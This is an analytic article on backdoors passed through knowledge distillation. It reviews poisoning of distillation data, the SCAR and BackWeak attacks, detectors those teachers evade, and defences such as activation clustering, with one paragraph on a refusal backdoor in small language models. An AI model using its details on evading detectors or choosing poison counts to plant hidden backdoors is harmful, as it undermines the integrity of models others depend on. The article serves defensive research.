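On ImageNet, which has larger pictures, Ma and colleagues chose ten classes and tried to make students mistake Chihuahuas for Egyptian cats. The poisoned pictures came from an image generator, carried a white patch and were labelled "Egyptian cat". They looked enough like Egyptian cats for the teacher to give them the same label. Some of the networks were ResNets and others were DeiTs, which are image classifiers built on the transformer architecture.

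| Teacher and student | λ | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Attack success rate, clean data | Attack success rate, poisoned data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, ResNet | 0.5 | 81% | 80% | 7% | 94% |
| ResNet, ResNet | 1 | 77% | 51% | 9% | 90% |
| ResNet, DeiT | 0.5 | 82% | 82% | 39% | 98% |
| ResNet, DeiT | 1 | 67% | 66% | 19% | 92% |
| DeiT, DeiT | 0.5 | 83% | 83% | 29% | 98% |
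| DeiT, DeiT | 1 | 71% | 70% | 22% | 94% |

The poisoned ResNet student at λ = 1 lost 26 points of accuracy, which a firm would notice in an ordinary test. In the other five cases the loss was at most one point.

The high baselines are a bigger problem for detecting the backdoor. A DeiT student distilled on clean data from a ResNet teacher still assigned 39% of Chihuahua images containing the trigger to the target class. Poisoning raised the rate by 59 percentage points for this student, compared with 87 for the ResNet student at the same weight. If the test used ImageNet's standard validation set, which has only 50 images per class, 39% is about 20 images, so the exact figure is uncertain.

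The baseline may arise because the student confuses Chihuahuas with Egyptian cats even without the patch, or because the patch accidentally acts as an adversarial perturbation. *BackWeak* makes the latter criticism of many earlier attacks. Testing the clean student on the same Chihuahuas without the patch would distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a 39% rate in a firm's own transformer student would not prove poisoning.

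Another experiment in the same paper raises doubts about the high success rates. The researchers varied λ again and tested on two sets of pictures with the patch. On generated pictures that looked like Egyptian cats, the success rate was above 90% at every value of λ. On ordinary pictures of Chihuahuas, it was only about 2% at λ = 0 and 19% at λ = 1. They explain that the distillation data contained no ordinary Chihuahuas with the patch and a cat label, so the patch alone had a weak effect.

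But the rates of 90–98% in the table are also supposed to be for Chihuahuas with the patch. Both sets of results can be right only if the low rates come from students that were poisoned differently, but the explanation suggests they were not. If the low rates are for the same students, those students had mostly learned to recognise pictures that resemble Egyptian cats, which is not a backdoor. The description of the experiment also can't be right, because students at λ = 0 could not have called about 70% of the cat-like pictures "Chihuahua" and more than 90% of the same pictures "Egyptian cat".

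The evidence that a student with a clean teacher can acquire a backdoor therefore rests mainly on CIFAR. The ImageNet experiment still shows how the attack could become harder to notice. If a generated picture looks like an Egyptian cat, its label and the teacher's answer are both correct, so the teacher has no error to correct. The only thing wrong with the data is a white patch on pictures of one class.

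### How far the evidence reaches

Ma and colleagues tested one source class and one target class in each dataset. Their description of the set-up lists deer and frog for CIFAR-100 too, but CIFAR-100 contains neither class, and they say elsewhere that they used a different pair for it. They expect similar results wherever an attacker can reliably make the teacher misclassify images as a chosen class, but they did not test other pairs, and some may be much harder than others. They studied only image classification and ran no detector on the poisoned data or the students. A trigger that works on only one class can be difficult for detectors to find.

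The experiments assume a strong attacker who can insert pictures of its choice into the distillation data. The trigger must reach the student's training unchanged. Cropping, resizing or filtering might interfere with this, and the researchers do not claim that the attack survives such steps. The attacker also has to know which pictures the teacher misclassifies. This is easy to check if the teacher is a public download and harder if it is private, although different networks often misclassify the same pictures.

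No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Recent work on distillation has mostly studied the reverse case. In Lee and colleagues and in *BackWeak*, the attacker has full control over the teacher's training but none over the distillation data, so neither study tests whether a clean teacher protects a student from poisoned data.

In the nearest later experiment, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026, *Inherited or Learned?*) trained small language models on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained a rare string as a trigger. The backdoor was a fixed refusal to answer. The main experiments used teachers that already had the backdoor, so they do not replicate the attack on a clean teacher. But the researchers also trained students without a teacher, using human-written answers to the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. When the trigger came at the end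 of the prompt, students from the Llama and Gemma families refused 87–93% of triggered prompts. The smallest student, from the Qwen family, refused only about 10%, compared with 95% after distillation from a backdoored teacher.

These results show that about 150 poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor when nothing counteracts them. They do not show whether a clean teacher would have prevented it, because a student without a teacher corresponds to λ = 0, where there is no veto. Sumit and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Souly's group, which found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. If that holds for distillation too, a firm cannot protect itself by mixing doubtful pictures with a larger number of good ones.

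A firm that finds a backdoor in its student can investigate the source by training a second student on the same data and labels without the teacher. If the backdoor appears again, the data are enough to produce it. If it doesn't, the teacher's outputs contributed to it, but the teacher may still be clean, because those outputs include its mistakes on the poisoned pictures.

### Protecting the distillation data

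Ma and colleagues propose several defences for the distillation data but test none of them:

- The firm could make small changes to each picture, such as a slight shift, and reject it if the teacher's answer changes. It could also reject pictures on which the teacher's confidence is low.
- It could group the pictures by the teacher's internal features and look for similar pictures that the teacher repeatedly assigns to an unrelated class. Whether clustering of this kind would find the poisoned pictures is a separate question.
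- It could search the data for a fixed pattern that recurs in many pictures, since the attack needs a constant trigger.

A stability test makes sense because many adversarial alterations are fragile. The confidence check looks weaker, since the researchers attribute their best results to the teacher's high confidence in the wrong class. Generated pictures that really look like the target class could pass both checks, and a search for misplaced pictures would find few of them. The repeated patch is therefore the most promising clue.

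Each filter also removes some good pictures, and a student needs variety in its data to learn well. A teacher's answers are often least stable on unusual pictures, so a strict filter could discard pictures of the rare species for which the firm wanted more data. Ma's group leave the trade-off between filtering and distillation quality to later research.

Inspecting a random sample of the data by eye would take little effort. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. A reviewer might notice a small white square on a deer labelled "frog", but could easily mistake the same square on a correctly labelled cat for a flaw in the image. An attacker could also choose a less visible trigger.

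Ma and colleagues recommend a more general safeguard, which is to protect the provenance and integrity of the distillation data as carefully as those of the teacher. For the plant app, this means knowing who took each photograph and whether anybody has altered it since. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can show that a picture is identical to the one the collection published, but not that it was sound when its contributor uploaded it. If a picture was poisoned before upload, a record of contributors is still useful, because a firm that finds the picture can remove everything from the same source and distil the student again.

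If the firm can't trace part of its data, it can leave that part out and accept a less accurate student, or use it and check both the untraced pictures and the finished student for a backdoor. A clean teacher doesn't make either check unnecessary. In the CIFAR experiments, poisoning about 1% of the distillation data was enough to backdoor a student whose teacher was clean.

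## A teacher that passes its audit and still yields a backdoored student

Suppose instead that the firm distils only on its own untampered photographs but downloads the teacher from a public repository. The repository's scan raised no alarm, so the teacher is clean by test, and the firm knows nothing else about it. Chen and colleagues designed an attack called SCAR for this situation and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

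The attacker trains and uploads the teacher, the platform scans it, and the firm distils it. The attacker has no influence after the upload and does not know which detectors the platform will run, what kind of student the firm wants or how the firm will distil it. The teacher classifies pictures correctly, even those that contain the trigger. Its students also do well on ordinary pictures, but they assign most pictures with the trigger to the attacker's target class. The researchers describe this as a dormant backdoor that distillation activates. Others dispute that description, which affects what a detector should look for.

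### How well the attack works

The table gives attack success rates for a ResNet-50 teacher and three small students. MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 are convolutional networks, and EfficientViT is a transformer. Each range covers response-based, feature-based and relation-based distillation.

| Dataset | Teacher | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | EfficientViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 99.9% | 98–99% | 77–90% |
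| ImageNet, 50 classes | 2.1% | 74–92% | 58–73% | 53–61% |

Two other teachers gave similar results on CIFAR-10. A VGG-19, an older convolutional design, had a rate of 1.5%, and its students had rates of 73–99.7%. A vision transformer (ViT) had a rate of 1.7%, and its students had rates of 81–98%. Changing the distillation weight had little effect in the range that Chen and colleagues tried. They raised λ from 0.5 to 0.83 (converted to the notation used here), and the rate on MobileNet-V2 never fell below 94%.

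They also distilled the CIFAR-10 teacher on pictures from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but a different mix of images. The success rate on the students was between 55% and 76%. The teacher classified only 69% of the CINIC-10 pictures correctly, so a firm in this position might well have looked for a better teacher.

The attack makes the teacher somewhat less accurate. On CIFAR-10 the teacher scored 92.5%, against 94.1% for an untampered ResNet-50, and on the ImageNet subset it scored 64.3% against 70.1%. A platform could notice the ImageNet gap only if it knew what an untampered version of the model should score. The CIFAR-10 students lost at most 1.3 percentage points compared with students of an untampered teacher. MobileNet-V2 lost 5–7 points on ImageNet, but this may be partly because the researchers stopped training a student once it matched its teacher's accuracy, which happens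 sooner when the teacher is weaker.

The paper gives no error bars, so differences of a few points between students mean little, but the difference between 1.5% in the teacher and 99.9% in the student is far too large to be noise.

### What the audits of the teacher found

Chen and colleagues ran seven detectors on their CIFAR-10 teachers. They ran the first three in the table on the ResNet-50, the VGG-19 and the ViT, and ran the other four five times each on a ResNet-50.

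| Detector | What it looks for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | A class that an unusually small pattern can reach (alarm above an index of 2) | ResNet-50 and ViT passed, with highest indices of 1.15 and 1.02; VGG-19 raised an alarm for two classes, at 2.01 and 2.10 |
| BTI-DBF | A reconstructed trigger that sends over half of the test images to one class | Alarm for ResNet-50 (71%) and VGG-19 (56%); ViT passed (11%) |
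| SCALE-UP | Triggered images whose classification stays unusually stable as their pixel values are multiplied | Triggered images were no more stable than clean ones |
| A2D | Unusual sensitivity to adversarial changes made for a different model | Scores of 0.03–0.21, which the paper calls low |
| BAN | A reconstructed trigger, found with the help of disturbances to the model's weights | Named four different classes in five runs, never the target class |
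| MDTD | Triggered images that lie unusually far from the boundary between classes | F1 score of 0.02–0.06 |
| TED | Triggered images that take an unusual path through the layers | F1 score of 0.01–0.04 |

The F1 score combines the share of triggered images that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It runs from 0 to 1, so the low scores of MDTD and TED mean that they missed almost all the triggered images.

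The abstract calls the backdoors "dormant and undetectable". "Undetectable" here means only that seven existing detectors did not identify the attacker's target class in a handful of models, which is a much weaker claim than the cryptographic undetectability discussed earlier.

Even this weaker claim needs qualifying, because some of the detectors did flag the teachers. The attacker's target was class 0, which is aeroplanes in CIFAR-10's standard numbering. Neural Cleanse flagged the VGG-19 teacher but identified frogs and trucks as the targets, and BTI-DBF flagged two of the three teachers but identified birds both times. The paper counts all of these as detector failures, which is reasonable if the question is whether the detector recovered this particular backdoor. But a platform doesn't know the target class and has no reason to care whether the detector identified it correctly. A platform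 that rejects every flagged model would have rejected the VGG-19 and ResNet-50 teachers before any firm could distil a student from them. Only the ViT passed both detectors.

The paper doesn't report how often the same detectors flag clean models of the same kind, so we can't tell whether those alarms were luck. If BTI-DBF wrongly flags one clean classifier in twenty, it would flag at least two out of three only 0.7% of the time, and the alarms would be good evidence that it had reacted to the tampering. If it flags half of all clean classifiers, two alarms out of three are unremarkable. It flagged the bird class in two quite different architectures, which suggests that birds may be an easy class to reach in any CIFAR-10 classifier. Neural Cleanse also has a record of false alarms, as *SecurityNet* found, and its two alarms here only just crossed the threshold.

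BAN's results are harder to interpret. BAN reports the class that its reconstructed trigger reaches most often, but the paper does not say whether that result would have counted as an alarm. The reported class changed from run to run, which looks more like noise than a reaction to something in the model. The paper gives neither A2D's alarm threshold nor a clean model's score, so readers cannot judge how low A2D's scores are.

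The results for SCALE-UP, MDTD and TED provide little evidence of how well the teacher is disguised. These detectors check whether a single input contains a working trigger. The researchers gave them triggered images, which a platform would not have, but the ResNet-50 teacher assigned only 1.5% of such images to the target class. The detectors look for a backdoor's effect on an image, and here there was almost none, so their failure follows almost directly from the teacher's low attack success rate.

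The audits support a narrower conclusion than the abstract's. A SCAR teacher can pass several respected tests, and no detector in the study identified the right class. Nobody has yet shown how a platform running these tests with sensible thresholds would treat SCAR teachers compared with clean ones.

Neural Cleanse looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach, but an audit might detect a SCAR teacher by looking for one that is unusually hard to reach. This is untested. A SCAR teacher has learned to classify images correctly despite a pattern that points towards the target class, which might make that class harder to reach. The published indices can't confirm this, because Neural Cleanse reports only how far a class is on the easy side. The target class had an index of zero in all three teachers, but so did the car class.

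### Repairing the teacher before distillation

A cautious firm might skip detection and try to clean the teacher anyway. Chen and colleagues tested two standard repairs on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, then distilled a MobileNet-V2 from the result. Fine-pruning removes units that clean images barely activate, then trains the model a little further. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and trains the original to match the copy's intermediate layers.

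Neither NAD nor fine-pruning protected the students. The attack success rate on them was 89–99.9% after NAD, depending on the kind of distillation, and 97–99.5% after fine-pruning. Both repairs also raised the teacher's rate, from 1.5% to 9.6% with NAD and to 5.9% with fine-pruning. The researchers suggest that the repairs damaged whatever was masking the backdoor and partly exposed it. They don't consider SCAR undefeatable.

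A newer repair method may do better. It widens the gap between the suspected target class and the others, then prunes the channels involved. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports that the method works on "conditional" backdoors as well as ordinary ones, with as little as 0.1% of the clean data. But "conditional" also covers backdoors that quantisation or pruning activates, so this claim alone does not establish that the method works against SCAR.

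### A backdoor or a universal adversarial perturbation

Another possible explanation for the failed repairs is that the teacher never contained the cause of the student's errors. Shanmin Wang and Dongdong Zhao argue this in *BackWeak*, which appeared in November 2025, two months after the first version of the SCAR paper.

A universal adversarial perturbation behaves just like a backdoor trigger when applied to inputs, but it exploits a weakness that nobody planted. A perturbation found on one model often works on others with different architectures, whereas a backdoor trigger should have little effect on models that nobody has tampered with.

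Trying the trigger on an untampered model therefore tells the two apart. Wang and Zhao call a trigger weak if

$$\Pr[f_0(g(x)) = t] \;\le\; \Pr[f_0(x) = t] + \varepsilon$$

where $f_0$ is an untampered classifier trained on similar data, $g(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger, $t$ is the target class, and ε is a small allowance, usually 0.1. In words, adding the trigger may raise the share of images that an untampered model assigns to the target class by at most ten percentage points. If a student misreads images with a weak trigger, the weakness must have come from its training, whereas a strong trigger might mislead an honest student too.

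They argue that SCAR's trigger is a strong pattern that already misleads ordinary image classifiers, and that the attacker trains the teacher to answer correctly despite it. On this account, the student does not learn the teacher's resistance because the clean distillation data contain no images with the pattern, so it keeps the weakness it would have had with any other teacher.

### Testing triggers on untampered models

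Wang and Zhao first applied the control to ADBA, the attack from *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021), which SCAR builds on. They also applied it to their own attack, BackWeak, which shares the paper's name and uses a deliberately weak trigger. The teacher is a ResNet-34, and the ranges cover three student architectures and three kinds of distillation.

| Trigger and dataset | Untampered teacher | Untampered students | Attacked teacher | Students of attacked teacher |
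| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94% | 85–97% | 98% | 90–97% |
| ADBA, ImageNet, 50 classes | 1% | 1% | 90% | 54–96% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 3–5% | 99.97% | 61–99.9% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet, 50 classes | 6% | 2–4% | 99.9% | 70–99% |

The first row is damaging for ADBA because its trigger misled unattacked models almost as reliably as attacked ones. In six of the nine comparisons between students, the trigger misled the untampered student more often. A reader who saw only the right half of the table would conclude that a backdoor had survived distillation.

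On ImageNet, the same trigger had almost no effect on untampered models, so the attack must have changed the teacher there. But the result hardly counts as a backdoor, because the teacher's accuracy fell from 74% to 27% and the trigger raised the share of images assigned to the target class by only about 18 percentage points. Since the attack success rate was 90%, the teacher must already have been assigning roughly 70% of images without the trigger to that class. An ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem.

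These figures come from a reimplementation, because the original code is not public, and the trigger was fainter than in the original work. A stronger trigger might improve ADBA's results, particularly on ImageNet, but would also be more likely to mislead untampered models. When the trigger was weakened in a further CIFAR-10 experiment until it had no effect on an untampered teacher, the attack also failed, with a success rate of 8% on the attacked teacher and 7–19% on its students.

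The last two rows are evidence that real backdoors can pass through clean distillation data. The BackWeak trigger barely affects untampered models, so the students' errors must come from the teacher. Even a plain white patch, which changed an untampered teacher's results by less than one percentage point, reached success rates of 75–91% in the students. In the earlier experiments, backdoors with ordinary triggers almost never reached the student, but that result depended on how the attacker had trained the teacher as well as on the trigger.

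The backdoor in a BackWeak teacher, however, is already active. The teacher misclassifies nearly every triggered image, so anyone who tried the trigger on it would see the backdoor at once. Such a teacher can still test clean if the detector misses the backdoor, as SCALE-UP, the only detector in the study, did. But NAD removed most of the backdoor. For the ResNet-34 teacher, the attack success rate fell from 99.97% to 6% in the teacher and from 98% to 3% in the student.

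By contrast, SCAR's students still had rates of at least 89% after NAD. This fits the idea that repairing a teacher can remove what somebody put into it but not a weakness that the student would have anyway. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two groups did not apply NAD equally strongly. NAD lowered the BackWeak teacher's accuracy by 17 percentage points and the SCAR teacher's by only four, so a more drastic repair might have done more against SCAR.

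The BackWeak results also mean that a firm that doubts both its data and its teacher can't choose a distillation weight λ that is safe against both. A high λ protects the student from ordinary poisoned labels when the teacher is clean, but it helps the attack when the labels are clean and the teacher has a BackWeak backdoor. In the BackWeak case, the attack's success rate was 19% at λ = 0.1, 97% at λ = 0.5 and 99.5% at λ = 0.9. It also rose with temperature, from 21% at τ = 1 to 97% at τ = 5.

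### A simplified version of SCAR

Wang and Zhao built a stripped-down version of SCAR, which they call OSCAR. It keeps the strong trigger and a teacher trained to classify triggered images correctly, but leaves out the part of SCAR that accounts for how a future student will behave. If SCAR depends on planting something that only a student can activate, OSCAR should fail.

They varied the strength of the trigger, measured as the largest change it makes to any pixel, as a share of the full pixel range. The second column below shows the increase in the share of images that an untampered teacher assigns to the target class. This increase can't exceed about 90 percentage points, because a tenth of CIFAR-10 images already belong to that class.

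| Strength of trigger | Increase in untampered teacher | Attack success rate, OSCAR teacher | Attack success rate, its students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 14 points | 1.3% | 4–5% |
| 6% | 70 points | 1.4% | 30–34% |
| 9% | 88 points | 1.5% | 61–69% |
| 13% | 90 points | 1.5% | 84–88% |

At the highest strength, the simplified attack reproduced the main pattern of SCAR's results, with attack success rates of 1.5% on the teacher and above 80% on MobileNet-V2 students. The students' rates rose with the trigger's effect on an untampered model, and the attack became effective only when that effect was nearly total. With the weak BackWeak trigger, the students' rates were about 2%. The researchers also found that a trigger strong enough to work was plainly visible in the images.

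*BackWeak* concludes that this "confirms" that SCAR masks a strong perturbation in the teacher and does not create a transferable backdoor. The evidence shows that masking a strong perturbation is enough to produce results like SCAR's, but not that SCAR works only in this way. Wang and Zhao did not rerun SCAR, partly because preparing a single CIFAR-10 teacher took SCAR's inventors about 21 hours on a graphics card. Wang and Zhao also used a different teacher architecture, and the SCAR paper does not report how strong its trigger is.

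Their table also lacks the most useful column, the effect of each trigger on an untampered MobileNet-V2 student. At 6% strength, the pattern moved 70% of all images into the target class in an untampered teacher, but only 30–34% in the OSCAR students. The missing column would have shown whether MobileNet-V2 is naturally less sensitive to this pattern than ResNet-34 or the students picked up some of the teacher's resistance.

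### The evidence in the SCAR paper

The SCAR paper's experiments show that the attack depends on its particular trigger. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a plain white patch in the corner, the success rate on the students fell to 1–2%, about what ordinary classification errors would produce. With the trigger styles of three known attacks, the rate was 21% for slight warping of the whole picture and below 2% for the other two. SCAR therefore works with one special kind of pattern and does not let an attacker make an arbitrary trigger dormant in the teacher and active in the student.

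The paper reports that this pattern misleads even a teacher that SCAR has not altered, as well as a student distilled from that teacher. An appendix compares the pattern to a targeted universal adversarial perturbation and suggests that any accurate model trained on the same kind of data is likely to be vulnerable to it. The two papers therefore agree on much more than their titles suggest, but they still disagree on whether the SCAR teacher adds anything to a weakness the student would have had anyway.

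The "Benign" rows in the paper's tables can't serve as the missing control. They give an attack success rate of exactly 0 for all four untampered teachers and all 36 of their students, but the paper does not say which trigger was used. If it was the SCAR trigger, the zeros would refute Wang and Zhao, since the untampered students would be immune to it, and would contradict the paper's own description of the trigger. Zeros are hard to believe for any trigger. An untampered MobileNet-V2 with 92% accuracy misclassifies about 720 of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class. If those mistakes are spread evenly over the other classes, about 80 images, or 0.9%, end up in the target class with no trigger at all, so the zeros probably mean that there was no attack.

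One of the paper's experiments does suggest that the teacher plays a role. The researchers kept the same trigger but removed the part of SCAR that anticipates the student, leaving something close to OSCAR.

| Student | Attack success rate, full SCAR | Attack success rate, without that part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 80–84% |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 98–99% | 43–81% |
| EfficientViT | 77–90% | 5–54% |

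The trigger alone does not explain the student's backdoor, because the choice of teacher clearly matters too. The teacher's effect is largest for EfficientViT. With feature-based distillation, its attack success rate was 77% with the full attack and 5% without the teacher component.

Wang and Zhao answer this by suggesting that the more elaborate training stops the teacher's resistance from reaching the student. Both accounts predict the difference in the table, so only the rate at which the trigger misleads an untampered student can distinguish them. If the SCAR trigger misleads an untampered EfficientViT 80% of the time, then the full SCAR teacher, whose student is misled 77% of the time, has added nothing, and the simpler teacher has protected its student almost completely. If the untampered rate is only 10%, SCAR has added 67 percentage points, and most of the effect can fairly be called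 a backdoor. The true answer could also lie between these two cases and could differ between architectures.

### The information-gap explanation

Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical account of how a teacher can be safe and its student vulnerable. They divide what the teacher represents internally into three parts. *Z* is the information needed for the ordinary task. The backdoor-related information consists of a part Ω∥, which is bound up with *Z*, and a part Ω⊥, which is independent of the rest. They assume that distillation on clean images passes on *Z* and Ω∥ but not Ω⊥. If *T* and *S* are the representations of the teacher and the student, and *Y* is the output label for triggered images, then

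$$I(T;Y) - I(S;Y) = I(\Omega_\perp; Y \mid Z, \Omega_\parallel) \ge 0$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The bar on the right means *Z* and Ω∥ are already known. The proof expands both terms on the left and cancels the parts that teacher and student share. The remainder is a conditional mutual information, which can never be negative.

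In their interpretation, the student inherits the vulnerability, which Ω∥ carries, but not the information in Ω⊥ that lets the teacher resist it.

The proof is correct but establishes very little. The student's representation is defined as a part of the teacher's, so it can't contain more information about *Y*. The difference may be zero, and the inequality doesn't imply that the student will choose the attacker's class. The same inequality would hold for an honest teacher. Only the assumption about what distillation passes on is specific to SCAR, and the paper presents the analysis as preliminary.

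A second explanation in the same appendix is that a very accurate teacher gives outputs close to the true labels, so its student learns roughly what it would have learned from the labels alone, including any weakness typical of models trained on such data. The researchers think this may be why SCAR works with distillation methods it was not prepared for, and why it does worse on ImageNet, where models are less accurate and resemble each other less. This is close to Wang and Zhao's position, because a student that would have learned much the same from the labels would probably have acquired the weakness without the SCAR teacher.

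Chen and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to *BackWeak*. The SCAR code is public, so the question would not take long to settle. A test would train each student twice, once with an untampered teacher and once on labels alone (λ = 0), and apply SCAR's trigger to both. The published tests of the distillation weight go no lower than λ = 0.5, which is too high to show whether the effect disappears without the teacher. Even the BackWeak attack, which does depend on the teacher, barely changes between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9.

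### What each reading means for the teacher and for detection

If SCAR creates a backdoor that only distillation activates, the teacher was not clean for the firm's purposes, because it caused the student's errors. It still passed its tests and answered correctly even when the trigger was present. Replacing it with one that hasn't been tampered with would remove the problem. A detector could look for traces of the backdoor in the teacher's answers to clean images, or for a pattern that causes errors in this student but not in comparable students distilled from a trusted teacher.

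On Wang and Zhao's reading, the teacher's provenance is still bad, because somebody deliberately altered it. But the alteration made it more resistant to the pattern than an unaltered model, and the platform was right to find no backdoor in it. Replacing the teacher would not protect the student. The attacker did not need to upload anything, because the same pattern would also cause errors in students that other firms had trained honestly on similar data. Tools that remove backdoors would be of little use, and the remedy would be to make the student robust to such patterns, for instance by including perturbed images in its training.

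This reading also creates a problem for calibration. If clean students share the weakness, a detector whose alarm threshold was set by testing them should pass the SCAR student too. That result would be correct in a narrow sense, since nobody put a backdoor into the student. But the student would still misclassify nearly every picture to which an attacker added the pattern, so a firm needs to measure how vulnerable its student is as well as whether it differs from clean ones.

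On either reading, a large gap between how often the trigger works on the student and on the teacher should be a warning sign. The SCAR teacher assigns 1.5% of triggered images to the target class, and its MobileNet-V2 student assigns 99.9%. Untampered pairs seem unlikely to differ so much, because universal adversarial perturbations tend to work across architectures. The ADBA trigger, for example, misled an untampered teacher 94% of the time and its students 85–97%. If a firm finds a pattern that reliably misleads its student, it should therefore try the same pattern on the teacher. A large gap would suggest that somebody trained the teacher to resist that pattern. Without a gap, the teacher could still be backdoored, since a BackWeak teacher and its student both misclassify the triggered images.

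## Testing the distillation data: activation clustering

A firm that cannot trace all of its photographs can still search them for poisoned ones, without knowing what the trigger looks like or which class the attacker wants. The best-known method is activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). A backdoored network classifies a real frog as "frog" because it detects the features of a frog, but it classifies a poisoned deer as "frog" because it detects the features of a deer together with the trigger. The network's activations (the numbers that its units compute on the way to an answer) should therefore differ between the two images.

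### How the method works

1. Train a network on the suspect data, using the labels that came with them.
2. Take all the images with one label and record the activations of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its logits.
3. Reduce each image's activations to a few numbers that keep most of the variation, because clustering works badly with hundreds of dimensions.
4. Split the images into two clusters with k-means, which looks for the split that leaves each image as close as possible to the centre of its own cluster.
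5. Judge whether one of the clusters is poisoned, then repeat steps 2 to 5 for the next label.

The 2018 paper also tried three other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy. The difficulty lies in the last step. As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means splits every class in two, poisoned or not, so the firm needs a way to tell a meaningful split from an arbitrary one. There are three common tests:

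- **Relative size.** k-means tends to cut a single even cloud of points into parts of similar size, so a very small cluster is suspicious.
- **Separation.** An image's silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the other images in its cluster and b is its average distance from those in the other cluster. An average near 1 means two distinct groups, and an average near 0 means an arbitrary cut.
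- **Reclassification.** The firm trains another network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If the new network calls them frogs, the label was probably right. If it calls them deer, they are probably poisoned.

A cluster's size and separation can both be misleading signs of poisoning. If a tenth of the photographs of a plant show it in flower, those clean photographs may form a small, distinct cluster. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images and sets that also contained images with a natural backdoor trigger. The two ranges overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggers. Reclassification would show that the flowering photographs are clean, but it takes a new training run for each suspect cluster.

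Activation clustering assumes that the data contain poisoned images, that these images are a minority of their label, and that the network represents them differently from the label's true members. The last assumption can fail even for ordinary poisoning. The 2021 overview gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where the representations of poisoned and clean images do not separate well.

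### Spectral signatures

A close relative of activation clustering, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, scores each image and does not divide the label into clusters. It also starts from the activations of all images with one label. The score of image $i$ is

$$s_i = \left(v \cdot (h_i - \bar{h})\right)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the image's list of activations, $\bar{h}$ is the average over all images with the same label, and $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most. A group of poisoned images far from the rest increases the variance in its direction, so $v$ tends to point towards the group and the poisoned images get high scores. The firm then removes the highest-scoring images and trains again.

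To decide how many images to remove, the firm has to guess the largest share an attacker could have poisoned. The procedure removes the highest-scoring images even from classes that contain no poison, so it also discards good images.

### How many poisoned pictures the tests can find

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. In the experiment with the lowest poisoning rate, Ma and colleagues replaced 500 deer images with poisoned images labelled "frog". The frog class then had 5,500 images, 9% of them poisoned. If the poisoned images form their own cluster, a size test can find it.

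In the main experiments, the researchers added 5,000 poisoned pictures to the 5,000 genuine frog pictures. Separating the two groups perfectly produces two clusters of equal size. K-means also splits a clean class roughly in half, so the size test does not detect the poisoning.

Spectral signatures have the same limit. Suppose a share ε of the images with a given label is poisoned, the average activations of the poisoned and clean images are a distance D apart, and $v$ points from one average to the other. If we ignore the spread within each group, a poisoned image scores (1 − ε)²D² and a true frog scores ε²D². A poisoned image therefore scores 100 times as high as a true frog when there are 500 poisoned images, but the same when there are 5,000.

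Measuring the distance between clusters could still reveal the 5,000, because two clusters of equal size can lie far apart. Counting the images under each label could also reveal them, since the frog label would have 10,000 and most others 5,000. But a firm that collects plant photographs from the public usually doesn't know how many of each species to expect.

Very small numbers of poisoned images are hard to find for a different reason. k-means makes the split that removes the most variance. Separating the poisoned images removes ε(1 − ε)D². Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of true frogs in half along its widest direction, where its standard deviation is σ, removes about 0.64σ². So k-means isolates the poisoned images only if D is large enough that ε(1 − ε)D² exceeds about 0.64σ². The table gives the results of this rough calculation.

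| Poisoned images beside 5,000 true frogs | Share of the label | Distance D needed for k-means to isolate them | Size test, if it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1% | 8.1σ | Finds them |
| 500 | 9% | 2.8σ | Finds them |
| 5,000 | 50% | 1.6σ | Misses them |

An attacker might therefore escape detection by poisoning very few images or very many. But very few may not be enough to plant the backdoor, and Ma's group did not try fewer than 500.

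Their ImageNet experiment violates the minority assumption. They report that the distillation data contained ordinary photographs of only eight of the ten classes, and that the pictures labelled "Egyptian cat" were all generated and all carried the white patch. A test that compares images within one label therefore has no clean cat pictures to compare them with. A firm would normally have some cat photographs of its own, so this case is probably harder for a detector than a real one.

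### The teacher's activations or the student's

The original method uses a network trained on the suspect data, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes the same procedure for models that process code. In distillation, that network is the student. Ma and colleagues suggest using the teacher instead, which is appealing because the firm already has it and could filter the pictures before training anything.

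The teacher may be a poor choice of model for computing the activations when testing for this attack. It already classifies every poisoned deer as a frog, and its logits come directly from the last hidden layer, so the activations for a poisoned deer must resemble a frog's in the directions that determine the class. They may still differ in other directions. In a standard ResNet-18, that layer has 512 units, and the logits for ten classes depend on at most ten directions. That leaves at least 502 directions in which the activations could differ, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

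The student's activations should be more likely than the teacher's to separate poisoned deer from true frogs. If the student has learned the backdoor, its activations must respond to the white square, which true frogs lack. This is an inference, not a test result, and it may not hold for every kind of distillation. In feature-based distillation, if the teacher's activations mix poisoned deer with frogs, the student's may too.

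A cautious firm could cluster the activations of both models. It could also follow the 2018 procedure exactly by training a separate network on the labels alone and clustering that network's activations.

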